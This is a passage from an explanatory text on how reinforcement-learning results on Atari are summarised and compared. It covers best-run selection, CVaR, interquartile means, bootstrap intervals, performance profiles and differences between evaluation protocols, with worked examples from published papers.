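The calculation often gives a number of runs that is too large to be practical, as on Seaquest. The experimenter can then report the smallest gap that the available runs could have detected. Readers need that figure to interpret a finding of "no significant difference", which with five runs per agent on Seaquest is compatible with one algorithm scoring 50% higher than the other.

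## Best, worst and typical runs

After the last training run, an experimenter has a list of scores, one average per run, and usually publishes one or two numbers computed from it. The common choices answer different questions:

| Number published | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Best episode | How high has the agent scored in a single game? |
| Best run | How good is the agent if someone trains several and keeps one? |
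| Top N of M runs | How well does the algorithm do when training goes well? |
| Mean run | What do runs score on average, counting failures and lucky runs? |
| Median run | What score do half of all runs reach? |
| Worst run, or mean of the worst share | How badly can a single run turn out? |

### From the best episode to the best 5 of 50

In the 2013 DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues reported best-episode scores as well as averages, to allow comparison with HNeat's. DQN's best episode beat its average by 2% on Seaquest (1,740 against 1,705), 34% on Breakout, 85% on Space Invaders and 131% on Q\*bert (4,500 against 1,952), so the average can't be worked out by taking a fixed percentage off the best score. The test lasted a fixed number of steps, so the number of episodes from which each best score was taken depended on how long DQN survived.

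*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), which introduced A3C, compared the learning speed of DQN with that of four new algorithms on five Atari games. Each curve averages five runs. The DQN runs used five seeds with fixed settings. The runs for each new algorithm were the best five of 50, which had different learning rates drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.01.

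The caption explains this, but the two kinds of average look identical in the plot. Picking the best five of 50 runs favours good learning rates, which is ordinary tuning, but it also favours runs that were lucky at their rate. Since every run had a different rate, the 50 scores aren't enough to separate the two effects. An experimenter could separate them by using the 50 runs to choose a rate, training five new agents at that rate, and reporting all five.

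Henderson and colleagues listed how many runs seven papers of the period had reported. Two of the papers reported only their best runs, the top five in the A3C paper and the top two or three in the paper on ACKTR, another policy-gradient method. Henderson and colleagues call such selection potentially misleading, and consider the maximum return inadequate for a fair comparison. For example, in their own results with TRPO on Hopper, one published implementation had an average return of 2,021 and a highest average return of 3,229, while another had 2,965 and 3,034. The second implementation is 47% better by the average but 6% worse by the maximum.

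### Four summaries of the same three runs

*MHWA* (2026) presents an agent of the same name that learns 14 Atari games from recordings of another agent's play. Its appendix gives the score of every training run, averaged over 16 plays of the game, for both MHWA and JOWA-70M, an earlier agent of similar size retrained on the same data. In Atlantis, where the player defends a city against aircraft, MHWA's three runs scored 3,320,456, 1,078,588 and 673,156, and JOWA-70M's scored 3,167,275, 2,885,638 and 125,788.

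| Atlantis, three runs each | MHWA | JOWA-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | **3,320,456** | 3,167,275 |
| Mean | 1,690,733 | **2,059,567** |
| Median | 1,078,588 | **2,885,638** |
| Worst run | **673,156** | 125,788 |

MHWA has the higher best and worst scores, and JOWA-70M has the higher mean and median. All three MHWA runs scored more than 600,000 points away from their mean of 1,690,733. With so few runs, the difference between the two agents' means is well within the noise, at about 0.3 of its standard error, and the differences in best, worst and median scores are no more reliable.

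The paper's main table compares the same MHWA mean with a different JOWA-70M score, 228,825, taken from the paper that introduced that agent. MHWA's mean is seven times that score but 18% worse than the retrained runs. The published score is much closer to JOWA-70M's worst retrained run than to the other two, so it may have come from unlucky training, although the retraining also used larger batches and a different release of the data.

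In eight of the 14 games, one agent leads on all four summaries. In a ninth, Zaxxon, MHWA leads on three and the worst runs tie at zero. In the other five, including the extreme case of Atlantis, the leader depends on the summary. On Star Gunner, MHWA's mean is almost double JOWA-70M's (19,100 against 9,983), but its worst run scored 7,800, below both JOWA-70M's worst run (8,469) and the human score (10,250).

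### Extremes move with the number of runs

The mean and the median get more precise as runs accumulate, but they don't drift in any direction. The best run can only rise when an experimenter adds another run, and the worst can only fall. If run scores follow a bell curve, the expected-maximum result for checkpoints applies to runs as well. For an algorithm with a true mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200 between runs, it gives these expected values:

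| Runs made | Best run | Mean of the top 5 | Median run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,233 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 767 |
| 10 | 1,308 | 1,148 | 1,000 | 692 |
| 50 | 1,450 | 1,341 | 1,000 | 550 |

For the same algorithm, a paper with 50 runs would therefore report a best score 18% higher and a worst score 28% lower than a paper with five. Best and worst scores can be compared between papers only if the papers used the same number of runs.

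The "top 5" column applies to the A3C comparison. The best five of 50 runs average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of all 50, while five unselected runs would, on average, score at the mean. The bell curve is only a rough guide for the A3C experiment, because the standard deviation there includes the effect of the learning rate, and bad rates probably produced many poor runs. Some of the 1.7 standard deviations come from legitimate tuning, and DQN's fixed settings had presumably been tuned somewhat too. The rest comes from selecting lucky runs, an advantage the DQN curve did not have.

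Comparing algorithms by their best runs can also reverse their ranking. Suppose algorithm A has a mean score of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, and algorithm B has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 80. With three runs each, their best runs are expected to score about the same, 217 for A and 218 for B. With ten runs each, B's best run is expected to score 273 and A's 231, although a typical run of B scores 50 points lower than a typical run of A.

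Clary and colleagues point out that the same bias arises when researchers pick the trained agent with the highest *mean* score over test games, because that mean is a noisy estimate. Besides playing new games with the chosen agent, they suggest cross-validation, which uses one part of the scores to choose the agent and another part to measure it. They also recommend publishing the whole distribution of game scores for a few seeds, which shows how much one agent's scores vary between games but gives little information about how much training runs vary.

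### Runs that either work or fail

In some tasks a run either learns the task or learns nothing, so the mean score doesn't describe any of the runs. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, had a language model rewrite the code of learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. One of their tasks was MountainCar, where an agent that never reaches the top of the hill scores −200. They first trained a version of DQN evolved this way three times and got an average of −178.6. Ten runs of the same program then averaged −144.9.

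The ten scores explain the difference. Eight runs solved the task, with scores between −120.6 and −153.9, and two scored exactly −200. If a fifth of all runs fail, a set of three contains no failures 51% of the time, with a mean of about −131; one failure 38% of the time, with a mean of about −154; and two or more 10% of the time, with a mean of about −177 or lower. The first set of three included two failures. The unmodified DQN scored −200 in all ten of its runs, so the clearest way to report the result is that the evolved program solved the task in 8 of 10 runs and the original in none. If the two were equally likely to solve the task, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. With only ten runs, the evolved program's true success rate is still uncertain, anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

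Li and colleagues made the extra runs on MountainCar because its three-run mean was unstable, and they gave both programs ten. Adding runs only where the first result looks poor would normally favour the new method, since nobody adds runs to check a lucky one. The MountainCar result is strong enough to survive this. Other tasks in the paper with the same either-or pattern stayed at three runs, including two in which a simulated robot arm has to move an object or open a door:

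| Task | Program | Scores of the three runs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Original | 3.9, 6.8, 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| | Evolved | 2.9, 3.9, 2,887.3 | 964.7 | 3.9 |
| Open a door | Original | 1,651.8, 3,445.1, 3,621.1 | 2,906.0 | 3,445.1 |
| | Evolved | 380.6, 4,437.4, 4,481.8 | 3,099.9 | 4,437.4 |

The main table reports the pick-and-place result as a 141-fold improvement. One evolved run succeeded, and the other two scored no better than the original program. If the two programs were equally likely to succeed, a single success among six runs would come from the evolved program half the time, so this is hardly evidence of an improvement. Li and colleagues describe the result as a solution that "sometimes trains". On the door task, the mean rose by only 7%, while the median rose by 29% and the worst run's score fell by 77%. Three runs are too few to be certain of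 either of these larger changes, but a developer would want to know about both.

### Does dropping the failures help?

The best argument for reporting only the top runs is based on failures of this kind. Kumar and Nagaraj (2022), in *Introspective Experience Replay*, proposed a new way for an agent to choose which stored experience to learn from. They trained five agents per method on each of 13 tasks, averaged the best three, and found their method ahead on 11 tasks. They argue that when runs often fail outright, the mean of a few runs mostly reflects how many failed, and that the 20 or more runs needed for a steady mean take too much compute. They reject reporting the single best run because settings they had chosen by best result did much worse when rerun. They cite the A3C paper, which averaged the best 5 of 50 runs, as a precedent.

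A simulation of three imaginary algorithms supports the argument for averaging only the top runs. The algorithms score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 when training works, but each fails half the time and then scores 0. With ten runs per algorithm, the average of the top runs identified the best algorithm more often than the mean of all runs did.

However, every algorithm in the simulation has the same failure rate, so the failures give no information about which algorithm is better, and dropping them removes only noise. A version with two algorithms can be calculated exactly and allows the failure rates to differ. In the first two rows below, both algorithms fail half the time. In the last two, the algorithm that scores 1.0 when it works still fails half the time, but the one that scores 0.9 fails only 10% of the time, so it is better on average, by 0.81 to 0.50.

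| Failure rates | Runs of each | Top 3 picks the better algorithm | Mean picks the better algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (50%, 50%) | 5 | 69% | 62% |
| Equal (50%, 50%) | 10 | 95% | 59% |
| Unequal (50%, 10%) | 5 | 50% | 88% |
| Unequal (50%, 10%) | 10 | 5% | 97% |

The defence holds under its own assumption, though with five runs the advantage is small. When failure rates differ, comparing the top three of five runs identifies the better algorithm no more reliably than a coin toss. More runs then make the comparison worse, because even an algorithm that fails half the time nearly always has at least three successes in ten runs.

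Kumar and Nagaraj describe their method as reliable and criticise a rival for depending heavily on the seed. Their average of the top three runs out of five can't support either claim, because it leaves out the two worst runs. It might still be the better figure for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm plays when training works.

Reporting both the share of runs that succeeded and the mean score of those runs is better than reporting a single number. When two algorithms have the same failure rate, comparing the mean scores of their successful runs identifies the better one, provided each has at least one success. When the failure rates differ, the success rates show the difference that matters. The experimenter has to define success before looking at the scores. This is easy on MountainCar, where the car either reaches the top or doesn't. Atari games often have no natural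 threshold for success, so listing all the run scores is safer.

### When only one agent will be used

Someone who plans to train one agent and use it will get a single draw from the distribution of runs, and may care more about a bad draw than about the average. The worst published run is a natural thing to look at, but it depends on how many runs the experimenter made. A steadier measure is the mean of the worst share of runs, which statisticians and financial analysts call conditional value at risk (CVaR). With the $n$ run scores sorted from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and a chosen share $\alpha$ such that $k = \alpha n$ is a whole number,

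$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{(i)}.$$

For the algorithm with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 200, the expected mean of the worst fifth is 767 with five runs, 746 with ten and 726 with 50. The expected score of the worst run falls from 767 with five runs to 550 with 50. CVaR also falls slightly as runs are added, but readers can roughly compare it between papers with different numbers of runs if the papers use the same share. With five runs, the worst fifth is the worst run, and the worst 5% contains a whole run only if there are at least 20.

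*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses CVaR on the final scores of many training runs to measure the risk of getting a bad agent, and on many games played by one finished agent to measure the risk of that agent having a bad game. The paper also measures the spread between runs by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile scores. It first smooths each learning curve so that swings within a run don't count as differences between runs. The algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable.

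*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the same kinds of measure and explains that a small spread between runs lets developers find the best agents with fewer training runs. The MountainCar program, which has a large spread, has a far better mean and median than the original DQN, but the mean of its worst fifth of runs is −200, the same as the original's. A developer who trains it once has about a 20% chance of a useless agent, while one who can train and test three agents has less than a 1% chance that all of them are useless.

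The best run's score is the right number for the second developer, provided that the chosen agent is scored on a fresh set of games and the compute for all three training runs is counted. The first developer needs to know how likely the next run is to score below the worst one so far. If runs are independent and ties are negligible, that chance after $n$ runs is $1/(n+1)$, whatever the distribution of scores. It is 25% after three runs, 17% after five and 9% after ten.

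A related formula gives the confidence that at least a share $p$ of all future runs will beat the worst of $n$:

$$1 - p^{\,n}.$$

Statisticians call a range with this kind of guarantee a tolerance interval. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it doesn't keep narrowing as runs accumulate, because it describes individual runs, whose spread stays the same. An experimenter needs 29 runs to be 95% confident that 90% of future runs will beat the worst one seen. With five runs, the same confidence applies to only 55% of future runs, and with three, to 37%. MHWA's three Atlantis runs are therefore compatible with most future runs scoring below the worst of them, 673,156.

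Few Atari experiments can include 29 runs per game, so a paper with three or five should not present its worst run as a guarantee. It can still print every run's score, as the appendices of *MHWA* and *RLDiscover* do. This takes one table row per game and lets readers compute the summary they need.

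## Comparing agents across many games

An Atari paper usually covers between 26 and 57 games, with three to five training runs on each. The experimenter has to draw one overall conclusion from one or two hundred scores. Human-normalised scores put the games on a common scale, but an agent can still score 50 times the human reference on one game and nothing on another.

When Bellemare and colleagues introduced the ALE in 2012, they compared five simple learners. One of them, LSH, had a much higher average normalised score than the rest, but its lead came entirely from one game, Zaxxon, and did not appear in the median.

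### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Here are invented human-normalised scores for one agent, with four runs on each of five games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Game average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| E | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 16 |

The agent beats the person on only two of the five games, but the mean of its game averages is 3.65, which suggests that it is several times better than a person. The mean is this high because game E supplies 88% of the total. The median is 0.70, the average for game C. A change in another game's average would affect the median only if that average crossed 0.70.

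Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pool all the run scores, ignoring which game each came from. Here there are 20.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Drop the lowest quarter (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and the highest quarter (1.4, 10, 14, 18, 22).
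4. Average the ten that remain. They add up to 7.2, so the IQM is 0.72.

With $M$ games and $N$ runs per game, let $K=MN$ be the number of scores, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(K)}$ the sorted scores and $q = K/4$. Then

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K-2q}\sum_{i=q+1}^{K-q} x_{(i)}.$$

The three summaries respond very differently to changes in the scores:

| Change | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
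| None | 3.65 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Game E doubles | 6.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Games A and B fall to 0 in every run | 3.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Game E falls to 1.5 in every run | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In the third row, the agent has lost all its ability on two games out of five. The median stays the same, the mean falls by 2% and the IQM falls by 14%. The IQM does worse in the last row, where it stays the same although the agent has lost about 90% of its score on its best game.

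The pooling in step 1 changes the IQM. *MHWA* gives an IQM of 0.884 for its three runs on 14 games, with all 42 scores pooled. Computing an IQM separately for each run gives 0.837, 0.922 and 0.844, which average 0.867. Recomputing an IQM from a table of game averages will give a different number again.

### A hundred runs on 26 games

Agarwal and colleagues tested these summaries on Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent gets only 100,000 decisions, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers usually reported the median on this benchmark, because a very high score on one game can distort the mean. The study covered DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR, five algorithms designed to learn from little data. The original papers used 5 runs per game for DER, OTR and DrQ, 20 for CURL and 10 for SPR. Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on every game and tested each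 finished agent on 100 episodes. Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs for checking, the study used 18,200 training runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of graphics-card time.

With 100 runs, they could imitate what a single research group does. They drew as many runs as the original paper had used, computed the median over games, and repeated this 100,000 times. The medians varied widely from draw to draw, and the published scores were far above or far below the average across draws. For example, OTR's published score was higher than DER's, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be the better algorithm.

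The median was also biased when there were few runs. In the invented table, if bad luck lowers game C's average to 0.1, game B becomes the middle game and the median is 0.30. If good luck raises C's average to 1.5, the median is 1.20. The median can therefore rise by 0.50 but fall by only 0.40, so the errors do not cancel. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 improvement over the DrQ variant. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so comparing algorithms does not cancel it. The IQM was much less biased. Between 3 runs and 100, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

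In one test, a copy of SPR's scores was raised by a fixed percentage to see how many runs were needed to detect the difference. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with 100 runs, the medians of SPR and an unaltered copy of it could differ by 20%. The IQM needed far fewer runs, though 3 or 5 were still often too few.

They then looked again at published results on this benchmark and three others:

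| Benchmark | Published claim | After counting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | CURL beats DER | DER scores far above CURL's reported result when tested by CURL's own rule |
| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN beats Rainbow on the median | The two intervals overlap heavily |
| Atari, 200 million frames | C51 is much better than DQN | Intervals and score distributions overlap, if DQN uses a newer optimiser |
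| DeepMind Control (simulated robots) | Each new method improves on an older one | Most do not consistently rank above the methods they claimed to beat |
| ProcGen | UCB-DrAC improves on PLR | It has a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR on a random game |

The CURL result came from the test procedure as much as from luck in training. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training, which biases a score upward, and compared it with DER scores that were not selected this way.

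Overlapping intervals do not show that two algorithms are equal. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more. An interval for the difference between two algorithms is a better check. With five runs, the interval for the DrQ variant's median lead over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, and the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18. The DrQ variant's lead over DER is therefore real but could be close to zero, and SPR could be behind DrQ.

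### Intervals from resampling

Those intervals come from the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change in a repeat of the experiment by drawing new samples from the scores already in hand. A stratified bootstrap draws separately within each game:

1. For each game, draw $N$ scores at random from that game's $N$ runs, with replacement, so some runs appear twice and others not at all.
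2. Compute the IQM, or any other summary, from the resampled scores of all the games.
3. Repeat many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000).
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% interval.

Drawing separately within each game keeps every game in every resample. Drawing from the whole pool would sometimes leave out game E and sometimes count it eight times, adding variation that no repeat of the experiment could produce.

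With three runs per game, the interval comes out too narrow. For the mean, the reason is simple arithmetic. The resampled scores scatter around the average of the $N$ observed runs, which lies closer to those runs than the true average does. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}},$$

or 18% for three runs, 11% for five and 5% for ten. With many games, a nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Adding games does not fix this, because the shortfall arises inside each game.

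Agarwal and colleagues tested how often confidence intervals contain the true score by drawing small sets of runs from 200 runs of DER and treating the full 200 as the truth. The intervals were too narrow with three runs and about right with ten. Intervals for a single game did worse, and for many games they still missed the true score too often with 30 runs.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were much more pessimistic about bootstrap intervals. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic problems, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of several sizes and counted how often the intervals missed the true value. When every problem had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only somewhere between 50 and 100 runs per algorithm and problem. Even at 100 runs they were about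 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

Jordan and colleagues required the intervals of all eight algorithms to hold at the same time, and they summarised with the mean, which includes rare, very poor results that a small sample often misses. Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time. Ranking eight algorithms in one table is closer to what Jordan and colleagues tested, while comparing a new method with a single baseline is closer to what Agarwal and colleagues tested.

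Resampling, like a small pilot, cannot reveal a failure that did not occur in any of the runs. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which DQN learns PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of runs end with very low scores. None of their ten runs scored that low, which happens about 60% of the time, and four of the intervals they tried missed the true mean. One interval that makes almost no assumptions about the scores did contain the mean, but it is so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm could take 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

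A stratified interval also estimates only how the result might vary if the same group trained again on the same 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, to estimate how the result might vary on a different set, the intervals became much wider.

### Performance profiles and probability of improvement

A performance profile shows the whole set of scores in place of a single summary. For each threshold $\tau$, it plots the share of all runs that scored above it:

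$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[x_{m,n}>\tau\right],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the normalised score of run $n$ on game $m$. In the invented table, 55% of runs score above 0.5, 35% score above the human level of 1, and 20% score above 5. A higher curve is better. One freakish run can move the curve by at most $1/MN$ at any point, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean.

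The profiles of two good algorithms usually cross, so they often don't show which one is better overall. Agarwal and colleagues found that, at 200 million frames, IQN exceeded thresholds of 2 and above more often than Rainbow did, while Rainbow more often exceeded lower thresholds. A profile also doesn't show which games the scores came from. If one agent does very well at Pong and very badly at Q\*bert, and another does the reverse, their profiles can be identical. The shaded 95% band around a profile usually applies to each threshold separately, so the true profile falls outside it at some threshold more than 5% of the time.

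The optimality gap concentrates on the lower part of the profile. It measures how far scores fall short of a target $\gamma$, normally the human level of 1, and gives no credit for exceeding it:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,n}\max(\gamma - x_{m,n},\,0).$$

For the invented agent the gap is 0.39, and games D and E contribute nothing to it.

Probability of improvement compares two algorithms game by game. It takes every pair of one run of algorithm $X$ and one run of algorithm $Y$ and counts how often $X$ scores higher, with half a point for a tie. It then averages over the games:

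$$P(X>Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{w_m+\tfrac12 t_m}{n_X\,n_Y},$$

where $w_m$ is the number of pairs that $X$ wins on game $m$, $t_m$ the number of ties, and $n_X$ and $n_Y$ the numbers of runs per game.

Suppose $X$ scores 10, 12 and 20 on a game and $Y$ scores 9, 11 and 13. $X$ has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so its probability of improvement on that game is 67%. A value of 50% means no advantage. On ProcGen, several published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50 to 70%.

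The size of each win does not affect the measure. An algorithm that is 1% better than another on every game, with no variation between runs, gets 100%, and so does one that is ten times better. The measure can also rank algorithms in a cycle. If A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three games, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 3, 1 and 2, then B beats A on two of the three games, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two.

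### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The IQM is stable because it ignores half of the scores, including those from the hardest games and the worst failures. Patterson and colleagues therefore object to using it within a single task. They saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every small environment they tried, including a simulated lunar lander that flew off into space, and dropping those runs hides a real defect of the algorithm. They think the IQM makes sense across a collection of games, where nearly trivial games like Pong and nearly impossible ones like Montezuma's Revenge can skew an average without showing much about which agent is better.

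Some failed runs do lower the pooled IQM. If one run on game D of the invented table scored 0 instead of 1.4, a lower score would move into the middle half and the IQM would fall from 0.72 to 0.61. A failed run on a game whose scores are already in the bottom quarter doesn't change the IQM.

In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, one variant of the method ranked second by IQM but fifth by the median of one of the paper's two measures, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. On one maze, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The paper gives this as the reason to prefer the IQM, which describes typical performance without either extreme. Someone who needs an agent that works on the hard mazes would draw the opposite conclusion.

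Jordan and colleagues use the mean for that purpose, arguing that a summary meant to find algorithms that work reliably on every problem must include the lower tail. A simpler remedy is to report a second number next to the IQM. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the bottom quarter of scores, which is the worst-share average (CVaR) applied to the pooled runs of all games. This mean is 0.08 for the invented agent and would fall to zero if its scores on games A and B collapsed.

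Giving every game equal weight is also a choice, and it can determine which algorithm ranks first. Jordan and colleagues tested an alternative that computes the weights as the solution of a two-player game, so that no algorithm can rank first merely because the weighting suits it. This made the results less certain, widening the average interval at 100 runs from about 0.150 to 0.183.

### Rankings that change with the amount of training

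An aggregate score also depends on how long the agents trained. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained seven older algorithms both on Atari 100k and for the standard 200 million frames, which is 500 times as much play. When the 100k benchmark took shape, the best algorithms at 200 million frames were those that learn the whole distribution of future rewards, such as C51, QR-DQN and IQN. Developers of algorithms for small amounts of data therefore compared their algorithms with that family. They left out the dueling network, a simpler method from 2016 that separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better each action is than the others.

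With 100,000 decisions per game, the dueling network came out well ahead on two of the three summaries (the ± figures are standard errors):

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 ± 0.006 | 0.292 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.004 |
| C51 | 0.094 ± 0.008 | 0.311 ± 0.020 | 0.027 ± 0.002 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 ± 0.018 | 0.317 ± 0.020 | 0.034 ± 0.004 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 ± 0.004 | 0.217 ± 0.010 | 0.019 ± 0.003 |
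| IQN | 0.053 ± 0.006 | 0.205 ± 0.012 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |

The dueling algorithm's median score is more than twice that of any other algorithm in the study, a gap far too large to come from chance variation between training runs. C51 and Double DQN have slightly higher means, by about one standard error. The claim that dueling is the best of these algorithms on little data therefore depends on the median and the lower end of the scores.

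The omission affected DrQ, a dueling network that also trains on randomly altered copies of the screen. Its original paper reported an 82% gain over DER. Korkmaz finds that DrQ's original result is 11% better than that of a plain dueling network with the same settings, and that the plain network is 15% better than the 100-run repeat of DrQ by Agarwal and colleagues. Together, these figures imply that the original result was nearly 30% higher than the repeat. However, Korkmaz gave every baseline DrQ's settings, which may suit a dueling network better than the distribution-learning algorithms.

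Korkmaz also proves that such reversals can happen. The proof concerns simpler agents whose estimates are weighted sums of $d$ features, and it measures regret, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants, the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is about

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the error that remains however much the agent trains. More features make the first term larger but normally reduce $\mathcal{I}$. Take a small model with $d=25$ and $\mathcal{I}=0.02$, and a large one with $d=100$ and $\mathcal{I}=0.001$. After 10,000 episodes, the small model's regret is 3,500 and the large one's is 10,100. After 4 million episodes, the figures are 450,000 and 240,000, and the large model is ahead. The result applies to the worst problem in a constructed family, so it shows that a ranking can flip,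 and the Atari experiments have to show that it does.

The choice of games also favours some methods. Korkmaz points out that Atari 100k's creators picked its 26 games from those where their own algorithm or Rainbow did well, so an average over them does not represent Atari games in general.

Even with a fixed training budget, a comparison can change depending on which part of training the scores come from. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* compares its agent, Wayfarer, with DreamerV3 and others on ten hard games over 200 million frames. When the paper averages scores over all of training instead of the final 10%, Wayfarer's mean score improves relative to the other agents', and it matches or beats DreamerV3 on every summary statistic.

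### What papers report in 2026

The survey *World Models* (2026) finds that many papers on agents that learn a model of their environment still give only mean or median scores, without intervals. Other papers have adopted nearly the whole set of tools, helped by rliable, free software from Agarwal and colleagues. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap on Atari 100k with stratified bootstrap intervals, plus performance profiles and probabilities of improvement. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses five runs on each of the 26 games and reports the IQM with a 95% interval, a performance profile and the training time in GPU-hours.

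An IQM reported without an interval still doesn't show how uncertain the score is. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) adds a form of tree search to PPO and tests it on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game and 10 million steps per run. Its IQM over the last part of training is 0.374, compared with 0.357 for PPO, and the main table gives no interval for either. The same table lists 34 wins, 22 losses and one tie against PPO. If each game were a coin toss, a record at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about one time in seven.

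## Deciding whether two published scores can be compared

Deep Double Q-learning, a variant of DQN that Nagarajan and colleagues presented in 2025, averaged 234 points on Breakout. DQN itself scored 401 in its 2015 paper and 35 in the benchmark of Machado and colleagues. The new algorithm's score is 42% lower than the first figure and almost seven times the second. All three scores are correct, but they come from different tests. The useful comparison is with Double DQN, the method that Nagarajan and colleagues set out to improve, which scored 163 when they retrained it under their own settings.

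### The settings behind some well-known scores

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) extended the recommendations of Machado and colleagues into a protocol called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning). The table compares SABER with four other tests. Gorila is a version of DQN that Nair and colleagues ran on 100 parallel actors and learners.

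| Result | Randomness in the game | Action rule | Weights scored | Games and time limit | Runs per game | Actions | Training episode ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | No-op starts | ε = 0.05 | Best checkpoint | 30 games, 5 minutes | 1 | Only those the game uses | Lost life |
| Gorila, 2015 | No-op starts, or 100 human starts | As DQN for no-op starts | Best checkpoint | 30 games of 5 minutes, or 100 of up to 30 | 5 | Only those the game uses | Not stated |
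| Machado and colleagues, DQN | Sticky actions | ε = 0.01, as in training | Last 100 training games | 100 games, 5 minutes | 5 | All 18 | Game over |
| SABER, 2019 | Sticky actions | As in training | Last 100 training games | 100 games, no practical limit | 1, but 5 on 14 games | All 18 | Game over |
| Deep Double Q-learning, 2025 | Sticky actions | ε = 0.001 | Last three test phases | 125,000 decisions per phase, 30 minutes | 5 | All 18 | Game over |

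No two rows match, and the table omits other differences. For example, Machado and colleagues repeated each action for five frames, while the other four tests used four.

Other major papers also differ in how they test agents and report scores. According to *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017), the standard Double DQN test used ε = 0.05, and the dueling network's test used 0.001. DQfD, a method that learns partly from human play, reported the best stretch of 3 million training steps in each game, averaged over four runs. The DQfD paper's Double DQN scores on Assault and Video Pinball are very different from the original ones, and the overview could not find out why. A3C's curves show the best five of 50 runs, while Atari 100k results use 5 to 20 runs per game.

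The amount of training can differ even more. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained an agent of that name for 35 billion frames per game, 175 times the usual 200 million and about 18 years of continuous play. Its median human-normalised score was 1,354%, against 95% for DQN. The researchers warn that the published baselines used very different training regimes and computing budgets, so they also trained two versions of R2D2, the agent theirs builds on, for the same number of frames. One of these had a higher median, 1,452%, so the new agent's advantage was in games where rewards are hard to find, not across the whole suite.

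### The same DQN under different tests

Nair and colleagues tested the 2015 DQN agents from both no-op and human starts with the same weights, so variation between training runs cannot explain the difference in scores. DQN's raw score was lower from human starts in 43 of 49 games. On Asterix it fell from 6,012 to 125, below the 165 that random play earns from the same positions. The median of the published human-normalised scores fell from 93.5% to 47.5%.

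The change of test also affected the comparison with Gorila:

| | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, median of 49 games | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila, median of 49 games | 96.4% | 71 to 78% |
| Games in which Gorila beat DQN | 31 | 41 |

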